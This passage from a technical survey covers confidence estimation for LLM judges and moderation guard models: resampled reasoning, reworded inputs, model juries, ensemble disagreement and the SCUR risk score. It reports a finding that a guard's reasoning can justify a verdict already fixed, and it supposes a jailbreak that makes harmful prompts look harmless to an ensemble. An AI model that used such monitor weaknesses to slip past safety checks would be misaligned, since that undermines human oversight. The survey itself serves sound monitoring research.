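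That is a gain in accuracy, and agreement between chains isn't necessarily a good confidence score. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement as a confidence score for judges that reason before choosing the better of two responses. It worked best with ten samples at temperature 0.7. On questions with objectively correct answers, the ECE of the agreement rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.26 across six judges, and stated confidence had a lower ECE for five of them. When the right answer was a human preference, agreement was much better calibrated than stated confidence for the two Qwen judges, but worse for three of the four Llama judges. On a harder benchmark, agreement made Qwen judges underconfident and Llama judges overconfident, so an operator can't apply the same correction to every model.

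They got lower errors, between 0.02 and 0.08 on the objective questions, with a probe, a small linear model that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether the verdict is right. The probe needs one chain instead of ten, but it requires access to the activations and labelled examples for training. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe underestimated how likely the verdicts were to be right and mostly did worse than the other methods.

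Resampling a guard model's reasoning may not change its verdict often enough for the spread to be useful. Na resampled the reasoning of a guard trained to reason, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A simple classifier on the guard's internal state gave the harmful class an average confidence of about 0.67, both early in the chain and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is set before the reasoning begins, and that the reasoning is a justification for it.

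This and the climb from 9% to 99% can both be true, because an average over many inputs can stay flat while some probabilities rise and others fall. Chegini and colleagues also looked only at false alarms, and the models and the methods of reading them differed.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports even less variation. Two independent chains from its reasoning guard gave different verdicts on only 2.5% of texts. The share of texts on which the guard's verdict can vary must be larger, because two chains often match by chance. If chains split evenly on a text, two of them will differ half the time, so 5% of texts could account for the whole figure. If they split 90 to 10, two will differ 18% of the time, and it would take about 14% of texts. Either group could fill a small review queue, but only measurements such as AURC on labelled moderation data can show whether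 those are also the texts the guard gets wrong.

According to Na, a reasoning guard takes roughly a hundred sequential steps per verdict, so five chains take about five hundred, while a guard that answers directly takes one. In Na's comparison on a single Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters, training with reasoning gave an F1 of 81.35 and training without it gave 81.42. For a guard like that, it is better to drop the reasoning and read the token probability, which takes far less compute and gives a more graded score. Sampling several chains is worth the extra compute when reasoning improves the verdicts and different chains often disagree.

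Averaging one score obtained with reasoning and one without is a compromise that takes less compute. Chegini and colleagues tested this on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with it. On a set of questions about Covid, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning and 70.6% with it. Averaging the two scores raised this to 79.2% and required only one reasoning chain and one extra pass.

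## Spread across rewordings of the input

Rewording the input tests whether the model's verdict depends on phrasing. Repeated sampling can't test this, because every sample uses the same text.

### From flipped photographs to reworded text

The idea comes from image recognition. In test-time augmentation, an engineer runs a trained model on several altered versions of one input and combines the results. For a photograph, the engineer usually makes these versions by flipping, cropping or slightly changing the contrast, and averages the predictions. The method needs no retraining. Computer vision researchers have used it since at least 2012, at first to improve accuracy and later also to estimate uncertainty.

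Test-time augmentation was slow to catch on for text because it works only if the changes preserve the correct label. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, point out that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, while swapping one word can change a sentence's meaning. Moderation is harder still, since the label often depends on the wording. A paraphraser that turns a slur into a neutral term, or a threat into "I'm very angry with you", removes the reason to flag the post. The classifier should give that version a different verdict, so the resulting spread reflects a bad paraphrase and doesn't indicate whether the original verdict was right.

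In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, an early test on moderation data, Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) used cruder changes. They randomly inserted, deleted or replaced characters or words in comments on online articles from the CivilComments dataset, then averaged a toxicity classifier's scores for the original and the altered copies. The classifier was right on 92.3% of comments without the added copies. Character edits never helped, probably because changing one letter can turn a word into a different one. Adding one copy with a word edit made no significant difference, but adding four raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for all nine types of word edit.

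Lu and colleagues attributed the gain to the four copies agreeing more on good changes than on bad ones. The average overlap was 0.51 when the edits corrected a wrong verdict but only 0.23 when they spoiled a right one, so averaging removed more of the damage than of the corrections.

Kamoda and colleagues had less success improving accuracy. They asked seven language models 12,500 factual questions, with 30 versions of each question made by swapping synonyms, translating the question into another language and back, or deleting common words. Calibration improved in all four models for which they compared it, but accuracy rose in only three of the seven. They blame bad rewordings. After translation into Japanese and back, "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" became a question about "goodly places", and a synonym tool produced "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" One model had correctly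 answered Heidelberg to the original question, but seven of the versions led to Erlangen and only four to Heidelberg, so the combined answer was wrong. Accuracy rose in three of four T5 models when GPT-3 wrote the rewordings and the researchers dropped one kind of question that paraphrased badly.

### Generate, filter, score, combine

Today a language model usually writes the rewordings. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) generates all the versions in a single call, using a prompt with instructions to keep the meaning and the correct answer, vary the words and sentence structure, and copy any answer options and formatting instructions unchanged. The model that answers the questions can also write the rewordings. Rewordings from two stronger models gave no reliable improvement over those the small Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote for itself.

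The next step is to filter out rewordings that have changed the meaning. A strict test, taken from semantic entropy, keeps a rewording only if it and the original imply each other. A softer option is to keep every rewording but give less weight to those that differ most from the original. Such weights offer little protection against short edits. If a paraphraser drops the "not" from "I'm not going to hurt you", a measure of word overlap will rate the two sentences as almost identical. Neither method accounts for the moderation policy, so someone should also read a sample of the rewordings.

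The operator then runs the classifier on the original and on every version that passed, and records each flag probability p_i, or just the verdict if the interface hides the logits. Three summaries are common. The mean is the average of the p_i. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean. The flip rate is the share of rewordings whose verdict differs from the verdict on the original. They can give very different pictures of the same post, as these invented examples show (with a threshold of 0.5 and the original's probability listed first):

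| Flag probabilities | Mean | Variance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.99, 0.60, 0.95, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.026 | 0% |
| 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.0003 | 50% |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.041 | 25% |

The post with probabilities around 0.5 has the highest flip rate even though wording hardly affects its score. Its token confidence of 0.52 would have marked it as doubtful even without the rewordings. In the last row, the original wording has a token confidence of 0.95, and only the rewordings give a reason to doubt the verdict.

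*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean with a worst-case score, which uses only the version that gives an answer the least support. The worst-case score for the verdict "flag" in the last row is 0.40. The paper describes this score as robust but conservative, and sensitive to low-quality paraphrases because a single bad one determines the result.

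Checking five versions of a post takes five classifier runs plus the call that writes them, but an operator can limit the procedure to posts that already look doubtful.

### Rewording the post or the judge's instructions

A judge's input includes both instructions and a post, and an operator can reword either. If the reworded instructions state the same policy, the right verdict can't change, because the post is the same. Rewording the instructions also takes less work than rewording posts, because a person can write and check five versions once and use them for every post.

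Changing the instructions may push all verdicts in the same direction. If one version raises every post's logit gap by 0.5 and another lowers every gap by 0.5, verdicts flip only for posts with an original gap between −0.5 and 0.5, which token confidence already ranks as most doubtful. Spread across instructions therefore adds information only where a change of phrasing affects some posts more than others. Rewording the post itself can show that a verdict depends on one phrase in that post.

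Part of the spread across instructions comes from noise in the judge rather than from wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) presents a benchmark of 880 items, each judged under two phrasings of the same instructions. It warns that a judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt, so raw disagreement combines this noise with the effect of wording. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured the noise by having GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and repeating every setup unchanged at temperature 0. Rerunning the default setup moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. This is probably because the judge reasons before its verdict, so a tiny numerical difference can change one early word and everything after it.

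Telling the judge to put accuracy first raised the share of prompts whose outcome changed by 6.7 percentage points over reruns with unchanged instructions. The increase was 28.2 percentage points when the instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several other points. Both changes alter the judge's task, so a pure rewording would probably have a smaller effect. An operator who skips the unchanged reruns will mistake much of the judge's own noise for sensitivity to wording.

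*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers no simple rule for which phrasings make judges more consistent. It analyzes 50 judge prompts by features such as the role given to the judge ("You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge"), syntax, length and choice of verb. None of these features explained agreement between different models better than a random grouping of the prompts would.

A verdict can also appear to flip between rewordings because of how software reads the answer. Hua and colleagues, cited by Kozodoi and colleagues, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid answer matching and disappears when a language model grades the answers. Reading the logits of fixed verdict tokens avoids most of this problem.

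### Variance within and between wordings

The identity that splits a verdict's variance between reasoning chains works for wordings too. It is a case of the law of total variance. If p̄ is the mean flag probability over all versions, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i.

Here the first term on the right is the variance within wordings, and the second is the variance between them.

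The post's five wordings have flag probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.90. The mean is 0.80, so the total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160. The five values of p_i(1 − p_i) are 0.0475, 0.0900, 0.2400, 0.1275 and 0.0900, and their average is 0.119. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0225, 0.0100, 0.1600, 0.0025 and 0.0100, and their average is 0.041. These two averages add up to 0.160, and about a quarter of that total comes from differences between wordings.

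Nearly all of that quarter comes from one version, which scored 0.40. Without it, the mean rises to 0.90 and the variance between wordings falls from 0.041 to 0.001. If that version is a fair paraphrase, its low score is evidence of a real weakness in the verdict, but if it softened an insult, the post looks doubtful only because the filter failed to remove it.

The split is harder to estimate when the logits are hidden, because each p_i has to be estimated from a few sampled verdicts. With two samples per wording, the sampling noise in these estimates has an average variance of 0.119 / 2 = 0.060, which is more than the true variance between wordings. Even if the wording had no effect on the judge's verdicts, the estimates would still vary between wordings.

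Researchers often call the part of the spread within each wording aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the output, and the part between wordings epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. The second label is too broad, because spread between wordings misses cases where a model lacks knowledge but gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the input from gaps in knowledge. Its method varies the phrasing, the model's parameters and the random sampling one at a time, and measures the semantic entropy of the answers in each case.

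### SPUQ: agreement with the original answer

Two papers from 2024 turned rewording into a general uncertainty method for language models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, used three kinds of change that keep the meaning: paraphrases, meaningless additions such as extra line breaks or question marks, and different system messages ("You are a friendly assistant" in place of "You are a helpful assistant"). They could also raise the temperature. The model answers the original prompt and *k* altered ones, and the confidence in the original answer y_0 is

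c = Σ w_i × s(y_0, y_i) / Σ w_i,

where y_i is the answer to altered prompt *i*, s(y_0, y_i) is the similarity of the two answers, and w_i is the similarity of the altered prompt to the original. The weights act as the softer filter described above. For a yes-or-no answer, *s* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so with equal weights *c* is simply one minus the flip rate.

Their example is the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, although Jay-Z is 17 years older. Sampling the same prompt again would mostly repeat the mistake, but four paraphrases produced confident but conflicting answers ("Yes" at 83%, "No" at 97%, "Yes" at 94% and "No" at 95%), so *c* was 0.50. If the remaining probability in each case belongs to the other answer, about 70% of the total variance lies between the wordings.

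Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ, which samples answers to altered versions of a prompt, on five models, including GPT-4, and four question-answering datasets. It halved expected calibration error (ECE) on average compared with the baselines, which included sampling with an unchanged prompt. Paraphrasing gave the lowest ECE of the three kinds of prompt change in more than half the tests, and the benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

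The SPUQ results don't isolate the effect of rewording. Raising the temperature also lowered expected calibration error (ECE), and SPUQ could combine a higher temperature with altered prompts, using whichever settings gave the lowest ECE on 30 examples. A lower ECE also doesn't guarantee that correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Gao and colleagues report a higher correlation between confidence and accuracy in most cases, which suggests some improvement in this ranking.

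A more recent comparison of error ranking was less favourable. SPUQ came sixth of the eleven sampling methods that Wang and Zhang tested, close behind the best, with an average AUROC of 0.776. Inverse-Entropy, which checks whether similar rewordings lead to similar answers, came last at 0.756, though it had the lowest average ECE. SPUQ did better on GPT-5-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the test, where it ranked errors best on two of the three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.786 and 0.807.

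### Recovering a hidden probability

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, asked what rewording can reveal about a closed model that always returns its most likely answer. Repeating the question is useless there, because the answer never changes. Their proof covers a choice between two answers, A and B. Let *g* be the logit gap in favour of A at the average wording, and suppose that each rewording shifts the gap by a random amount *u*. The model answers A whenever g + u is above 0. If *u* follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) centred on 0 with scale 1, then

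P(answer A) = P(u > −g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

The same formula converts a logit gap into a token probability, so the share of rewordings that produce A equals the probability the model gives A at the average wording. At a gap of 2, both are 0.88. An operator who sees only verdicts could estimate that probability by counting how many rewordings produce A.

More generally, if rewordings shift the gap by amounts with scale *s*, the share becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−g/s)), which is temperature scaling with *s* as the temperature. With a gap of 2, raising *s* from 1 to 2 lowers the share to 0.73. When the model also samples its answers at random, Yang and colleagues combine the two sources of noise as s = √(s_sampling² + s_rewording²) and conclude that rewording mainly tempers the model's confidence.

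In this theory, if *s* were the same for every post, rewording would rank posts the same way as token confidence at the average wording. Rewording can beat the original post's token confidence under the theory only if the original's gap is unusual compared with the average over wordings, or if some posts are more sensitive to rewording than others. Yang and colleagues checked the logistic assumption for one model, one benchmark and one style of rewording, and found a close fit. They didn't test whether the scale is constant across questions.

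The experiments used three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three sets of multiple-choice science questions. A second copy of each model rewrote every question ten times in one of four ways: replacing words with synonyms, changing the structure, reconstructing the whole question, or expanding it with extra detail. Synonyms and expansion worked best overall. Both gave Mistral-7B an AUROC of 0.85 on the ARC-Challenge questions. The baseline's AUROC was 0.5, but only because it assigned every answer 100% confidence.

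Accuracy on those questions fell from 74% to 62% with synonyms and to 60% with expansion, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the questions' meaning. This loss probably inflates the AUROC, because a question spoiled by rewording tends to produce scattered answers and a wrong majority. It then counts as an error that the method detected, even though the method caused it.

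Rewording improved on sampling less consistently than it improved on the baseline. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.60 with random sampling alone, and adding any of the four kinds of rewording raised it to at least 0.82. For Llama-2-13B, sampling alone had a higher AUROC than sampling with any kind of rewording on all three benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.02 over the best kind.

### Dividing a fixed number of samples

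Every extra answer takes compute, so the fairest comparison holds the number of answers constant. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) fixed the total at 6 or 12 answers per question and divided it in different ways between paraphrases and repeats. Twelve answers could be one wording sampled twelve times, four wordings sampled three times each, or six wordings sampled twice each. They ran each setup five times on the first 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and the first 1,000 from Natural Questions, which uses real search queries.

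To measure spread in free-text answers, they turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and added up the variances along all the vector's dimensions. Like the variance of a verdict, this total splits exactly into a part within wordings and a part between them. With only two possible answers, it is proportional to p(1 − p). The AUROCs for 12 answers were:

| Model | Questions | One wording, 12 samples | Six wordings, 2 samples each |
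|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 base, 7B | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base, 7B | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Both chat models gained 0.03 to 0.05 without generating extra answers. For GPT-3.5, six answers to six paraphrases ranked errors slightly better than twelve answers to one wording, at 0.849 against 0.835 on TriviaQA and 0.696 against 0.692 on Natural Questions. These answer counts don't include the extra work of writing the paraphrases. More paraphrases weren't always better, since GPT-3.5 did best on TriviaQA with four wordings sampled three times each (0.874).

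The gain also depended on how spread was measured. On Natural Questions, plain entropy over the exact answer strings stayed at about 0.54 for GPT-3.5, regardless of how the samples were divided. The choice of measure should matter less for moderation verdicts, which come from a fixed list of labels.

In a separate test, Cox and colleagues compared paraphrases with other ways to vary GPT-3.5's answers. Paraphrasing improved AUROC more than meaningless extra tokens or new system messages did, and it didn't reduce accuracy. Changing the sampling temperature improved AUROC only when it also reduced accuracy.

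The base model, a language model not yet trained as an assistant, gained almost nothing. Cox and colleagues conclude that its uncertainty was already reliable for each single wording, and that training on human feedback made the chat version depend more on exact phrasing. To support this, they measured the share of variance between wordings. With six samples per wording, a model unaffected by phrasing should have a share of about 1/6, or 17%, from sampling noise alone. On TriviaQA, the chat model's share was 38% and the base model's was 34%.

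The difference is in the right direction but small, and the base model's share is also twice the expected noise, so sensitivity to wording can't fully explain why one model gained and the other didn't. A simpler explanation is that the chat model's sampled answers had lost information about its errors, and rewording recovered some of it. On both datasets, using six wordings closed about half the gap between the chat model and the base model with one wording.

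All these models are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the GPT-3.5 version from January 2024. Current guard models and judges have had far more post-training, which could make them more or less sensitive to phrasing.

### Where to add variation

Kozodoi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested newer models, mainly Claude 4.5 Haiku. They used 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, images and film reviews. They compared three ways to get several answers to a question: paraphrasing it, adding typing errors to about 5% of its words, and repeating it unchanged. The model reasoned before every answer and always ran at a temperature of 0.75, so the paraphrases and typing errors added variation on top of ordinary sampling. A majority vote decided the final answer.

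| Source of variation | Accuracy gain over one answer | Questions with split answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 points | 27.4% |
| Typing errors | 1.2 points | 37.8% |
| Sampling again | 0.9 points | 22.8% |

The disagreement figures exclude film reviews, one of the six benchmarks, because the model was so accurate on them that its answers hardly ever split. Paraphrases gave a significantly larger gain than resampling, though all the gains were small.

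Paraphrasing helped on one economics question, which gave the fragment "Tariffs and quotas" and four possible endings. Haiku chose the wrong ending, that tariffs and quotas raise the amount of a product sold domestically, and sampling four or six more answers didn't change the majority. Two of four paraphrases stated explicitly that the question was about domestic sales, and both led to the right answer, that the amount falls. The final vote was three to two for the right answer.

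Typing errors caused more disagreement but less improvement, because much of the disagreement came from damage to questions that the model could otherwise answer. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, they produced differing answers to 38.0% of questions, compared with 8.3% for paraphrases and 7.4% for resampling. A changed character in a formula can change the problem. Altering images and text together reduced accuracy on one benchmark below that of a single answer.

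Varying the input helps reviewers find a judge's mistakes only if it changes wrong verdicts much more often than right ones. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of posts. When posts are paraphrased, its verdicts differ between versions for 60% of the posts it gets wrong and 15% of those it gets right. When typos are added instead, the figures are 70% and 35%. Typos then produce about twice as many posts with differing verdicts (38.5% of all posts against 19.5%) and catch slightly more mistakes. But only 18% of those posts are mistakes, compared with 31% for paraphrases, so reviewers with limited time would find fewer mistakes using typos.

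The benefit of paraphrasing shrank as models improved. On a multilingual knowledge test, it raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 points for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 points (one question in 400) for Opus, the largest. Typing errors lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.25 points.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured only whether the majority answer was right, not whether split votes predicted errors. They warn against treating the vote as a calibrated confidence, since a majority can reinforce a confident mistake. The usefulness of a split also depends on which answer the operator acts on. In the tariff question, the majority was right, so the three-to-two vote would be a false alarm for an operator who follows the majority and a correct warning for one who keeps the original answer.

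## Disagreement among several models

Rewording a post and resampling the verdict both use the same trained weights, so a mistake the model learned in training can recur in every answer. A model that has learned to treat "kill" as a threat may flag "this joke kills me" in every paraphrase that keeps the word. A second model with different weights may let the post through, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt the flag.

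### Ensembles, dropout and juries

In a deep ensemble, an engineer trains the same network several times on the same data and averages the resulting probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this as a way to estimate uncertainty, with five networks as the default. The training runs differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, which is enough to produce different networks because training can end in many solutions. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

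An ensemble of five models takes five training runs, plus five forward passes for every post. That is practical for a small classifier, and Kivlichan and colleagues tried it on toxicity. For a guard model with billions of parameters, an engineer would probably start all five copies from one pretrained model, so they would share most of what they had learned.

Dropout avoids the extra training. It switches off random units in a network for each training example, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on, ran each input through the network many times, and used the mean and variance of the outputs to estimate the prediction and its uncertainty. They suggested passing uncertain inputs to a human, for instance when a post office sorts letters by zip code. *Calibrated and uncertain?*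 (2025) used 200 passes per input for yes-or-no classifiers and found that using 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

The amount of spread depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this as the main reason dropout's estimates are less well calibrated than an ensemble's. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles did at least as well as dropout in their tests. Dropout also suits current language models poorly. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that developers of very large models have been abandoning it in pretraining, and finds that models do better without it. Switching off units in a network trained without dropout may cause errors unrelated to the post.

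A jury is a group of models that judge the same case. Models from different companies can differ in architecture, training data and safety training, and the operator doesn't have to train any of them. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a jury of three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The paper measured agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On three sets of questions, the jury's majority vote had a kappa of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4 alone. However, Haiku alone slightly beat the jury on the third set, and telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73.

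At the prices of the time, running all three small models cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo. An operator who already uses a small judge would pay more, because each added judge requires another call. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that judges from different companies can make the same mistakes.

### Vote entropy, averaged entropy and mutual information

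Suppose several models rule on one post, and model *m* gives "unsafe" a probability of p_m. Let H(p) stand for the entropy of a two-option verdict in which "unsafe" has probability *p*. Vote entropy ignores the probabilities and uses only the verdicts:

VE = H(v),

where *v* is the share of models that vote "unsafe". Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

PE = H(p̄),

where p̄ is the mean of the p_m. Mutual information is the part of this entropy that comes from disagreement:

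MI = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m).

The subtracted term is the average of the individual models' uncertainties. Mutual information is therefore how much, on average, knowing which model produced the verdict would reduce uncertainty about it. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used it to choose which examples to label next, picking the inputs on which plausible versions of a model disagree most.

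Three groups of models, all with an average probability of 0.5, show how the measures differ:

| Probabilities of "unsafe" | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | Average entropy within models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | depends on how ties break | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half at 0.99, half at 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Half at 0.55, half at 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

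Predictive entropy is at its maximum in every row. Mutual information is zero when all the models predict 0.5, and makes up 92% of the predictive entropy when half predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01. Vote entropy is the same whether the models are split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01 or between 0.55 and 0.45.

The variance of the p_m gives nearly the same information as mutual information. Smith and Gal (2018) showed in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in the series expansion of mutual information. With half the models at 0.99 and half at 0.01, the variance between models is 0.240, which is 96% of the total variance of 0.250.

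For escalation, predictive entropy is usually the better choice. If the averaged probability is calibrated, a verdict at 0.5 is wrong half the time, whether the models all agree on 0.5 or contradict each other. Ranking by mutual information would put a post that every model scores at 0.5 at the back of the queue. Smith and Gal preferred mutual information because they wanted to detect images altered to fool a classifier. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy but low mutual information, so it would set off a false alarm only if they used predictive entropy.

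Researchers often treat mutual information as a measure of a model's ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that it instead measures how much different models' predictions diverge. If a post uses slang that was in none of the models' training data, and they all return 0.5, the mutual information is zero despite their complete ignorance.

The judges in a jury can differ in how overconfident they are, so one that usually returns 0.999 will move the average more than one that returns 0.8 on equally good evidence. Fitting a separate temperature for each judge before averaging reduces this problem. Guards in a jury may also follow different policies, so a strict guard and a lenient one can disagree about borderline insults even though each applies its own policy correctly.

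### Confident answers that other models contradict

The best reason to use a second model is that it may expose errors that the first repeats every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. The ten test tasks included factual questions, translation, summaries and maths.

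They measured how much one model's sampled answers differ from each other in meaning, and how much they differ from the other models' answers. Subtracting the internal difference from the cross-model one gives the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model. For a safety verdict, with a difference of 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, this has a simple form. If the chosen judge flags a post with probability *q* and the other judges flag it with average probability *r*, then

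internal difference = 2q(1 − q),

cross-model difference = q(1 − r) + r(1 − q).

Suppose *q* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.40. The internal difference is only 0.02, so the verdict would seem safe to act on based on resampling alone. The cross-model difference is 0.60, and subtracting the internal difference leaves 0.58. The result can also be negative. When *q* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.9, it is −0.06, because the other judges support the verdict more strongly than the chosen judge does.

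Hamidieh and colleagues compared two answers from each of the five models with ten from one model, so that the number of answers was equal. The cross-model difference ranked errors better than the internal difference. The part of the difference due to the choice of model was most useful where the chosen model's own answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal difference, this part was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. Moderation verdicts have a single correct answer only where raters agree on the label.

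### When disagreement equals error

Under one condition, the disagreement rate between models gives their error rate without any labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found and explained this pattern in image classifiers in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. They trained 100 copies of a network on the same 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, varying only the starting weights. The average error rate was 33.7%. Two networks with that error rate could disagree on between 0% and 67% of images, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped, but pairs of the trained networks disagreed on 30.7% on average. When the networks were trained on separate data, the error rate was 34.1% and the disagreement rate was 35.4%.

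The proof for two labels is short. Imagine training the network over and over, and let *q* be the share of the resulting networks that call a given post unsafe. Now take all the posts with the same *q*. Two networks picked at random disagree on such a post if one says "unsafe" and the other "safe", which happens with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the ensemble is calibrated, a share *q* of these posts really is unsafe. A random network gets each of those wrong with probability 1 − q, and each of the safe ones wrong with probability *q*. Its expected error rate is therefore

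q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every value of *q*, it holds for all posts together.

At *q* = 0.8, for example, the disagreement rate and the error rate of one randomly chosen network are both 32%. A majority vote would call all these posts unsafe and be wrong on only 20% of them, so the disagreement rate overstates the error of an operator who follows the majority. The two rates are also equal only across groups of posts. On a post that really is unsafe, a random network errs 20% of the time, while two random networks disagree 32% of the time. An operator could use the result to estimate the error rate on a week's unlabelled posts, but not to identify the wrong verdicts.

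When calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of calibration error that covers all the classes. For the networks that differed only in their starting weights, this bound was 0.098 and the actual gap was 0.030. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on picture styles absent from their training data, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. For pretrained networks, disagreement approximately equalled error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

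In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that the argument is circular, because checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

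Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured calibration on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. Calibration grew worse as disagreement rose, even on the CIFAR-10 images, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration therefore tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs, where an operator most needs an error estimate.

A new jailbreak might make harmful prompts look harmless, so that only 10% of an ensemble's networks flag each prompt that uses it, although 70% of these prompts are harmful. On average, two randomly chosen networks would disagree on 18% of the prompts, but a randomly chosen network would be wrong on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them.

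Their simpler proof shows that the disagreement rate equals the error rate that the averaged prediction implies. The same equality holds for a single calibrated model if one samples two verdicts from its token probability, so the result isn't specific to ensembles. Disagreement between hard verdicts therefore reflects total uncertainty, as predictive entropy does, and doesn't isolate the part due to differences between models. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement in their tests, which supports using disagreement to rank cases even if its numerical value can't be trusted.

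### SCUR: a risk score for judge panels

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied how to rank a jury's verdicts by risk of error in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* Their method, Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), needs no correct labels, but it does need each judge's token probabilities. The judges choose between two options, A and B, under the original conditions and sometimes under altered ones, such as a swapped order of the answers or stricter instructions. For item *i*, judge *j* and condition *c*, SCUR models the judge's logit gap in favour of A as

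z_ijc = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise.

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to it, and b_j is that judge's general lean towards option A. The term δ_c is the effect of altered condition c on all judges, and κ_jc is its extra effect on judge j. Both are zero under the original conditions. In a moderation jury where option A is "flag", b_j would include a strict guard's tendency to flag more than the others.

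Ba and colleagues fit the model on half of the items. For each new item, they estimate q_i from all judges except one, then predict the probability that the omitted judge gives to A. Repeating this for every judge yields three signals:

- Preference uncertainty, *U*, is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is the counterpart of predictive entropy.
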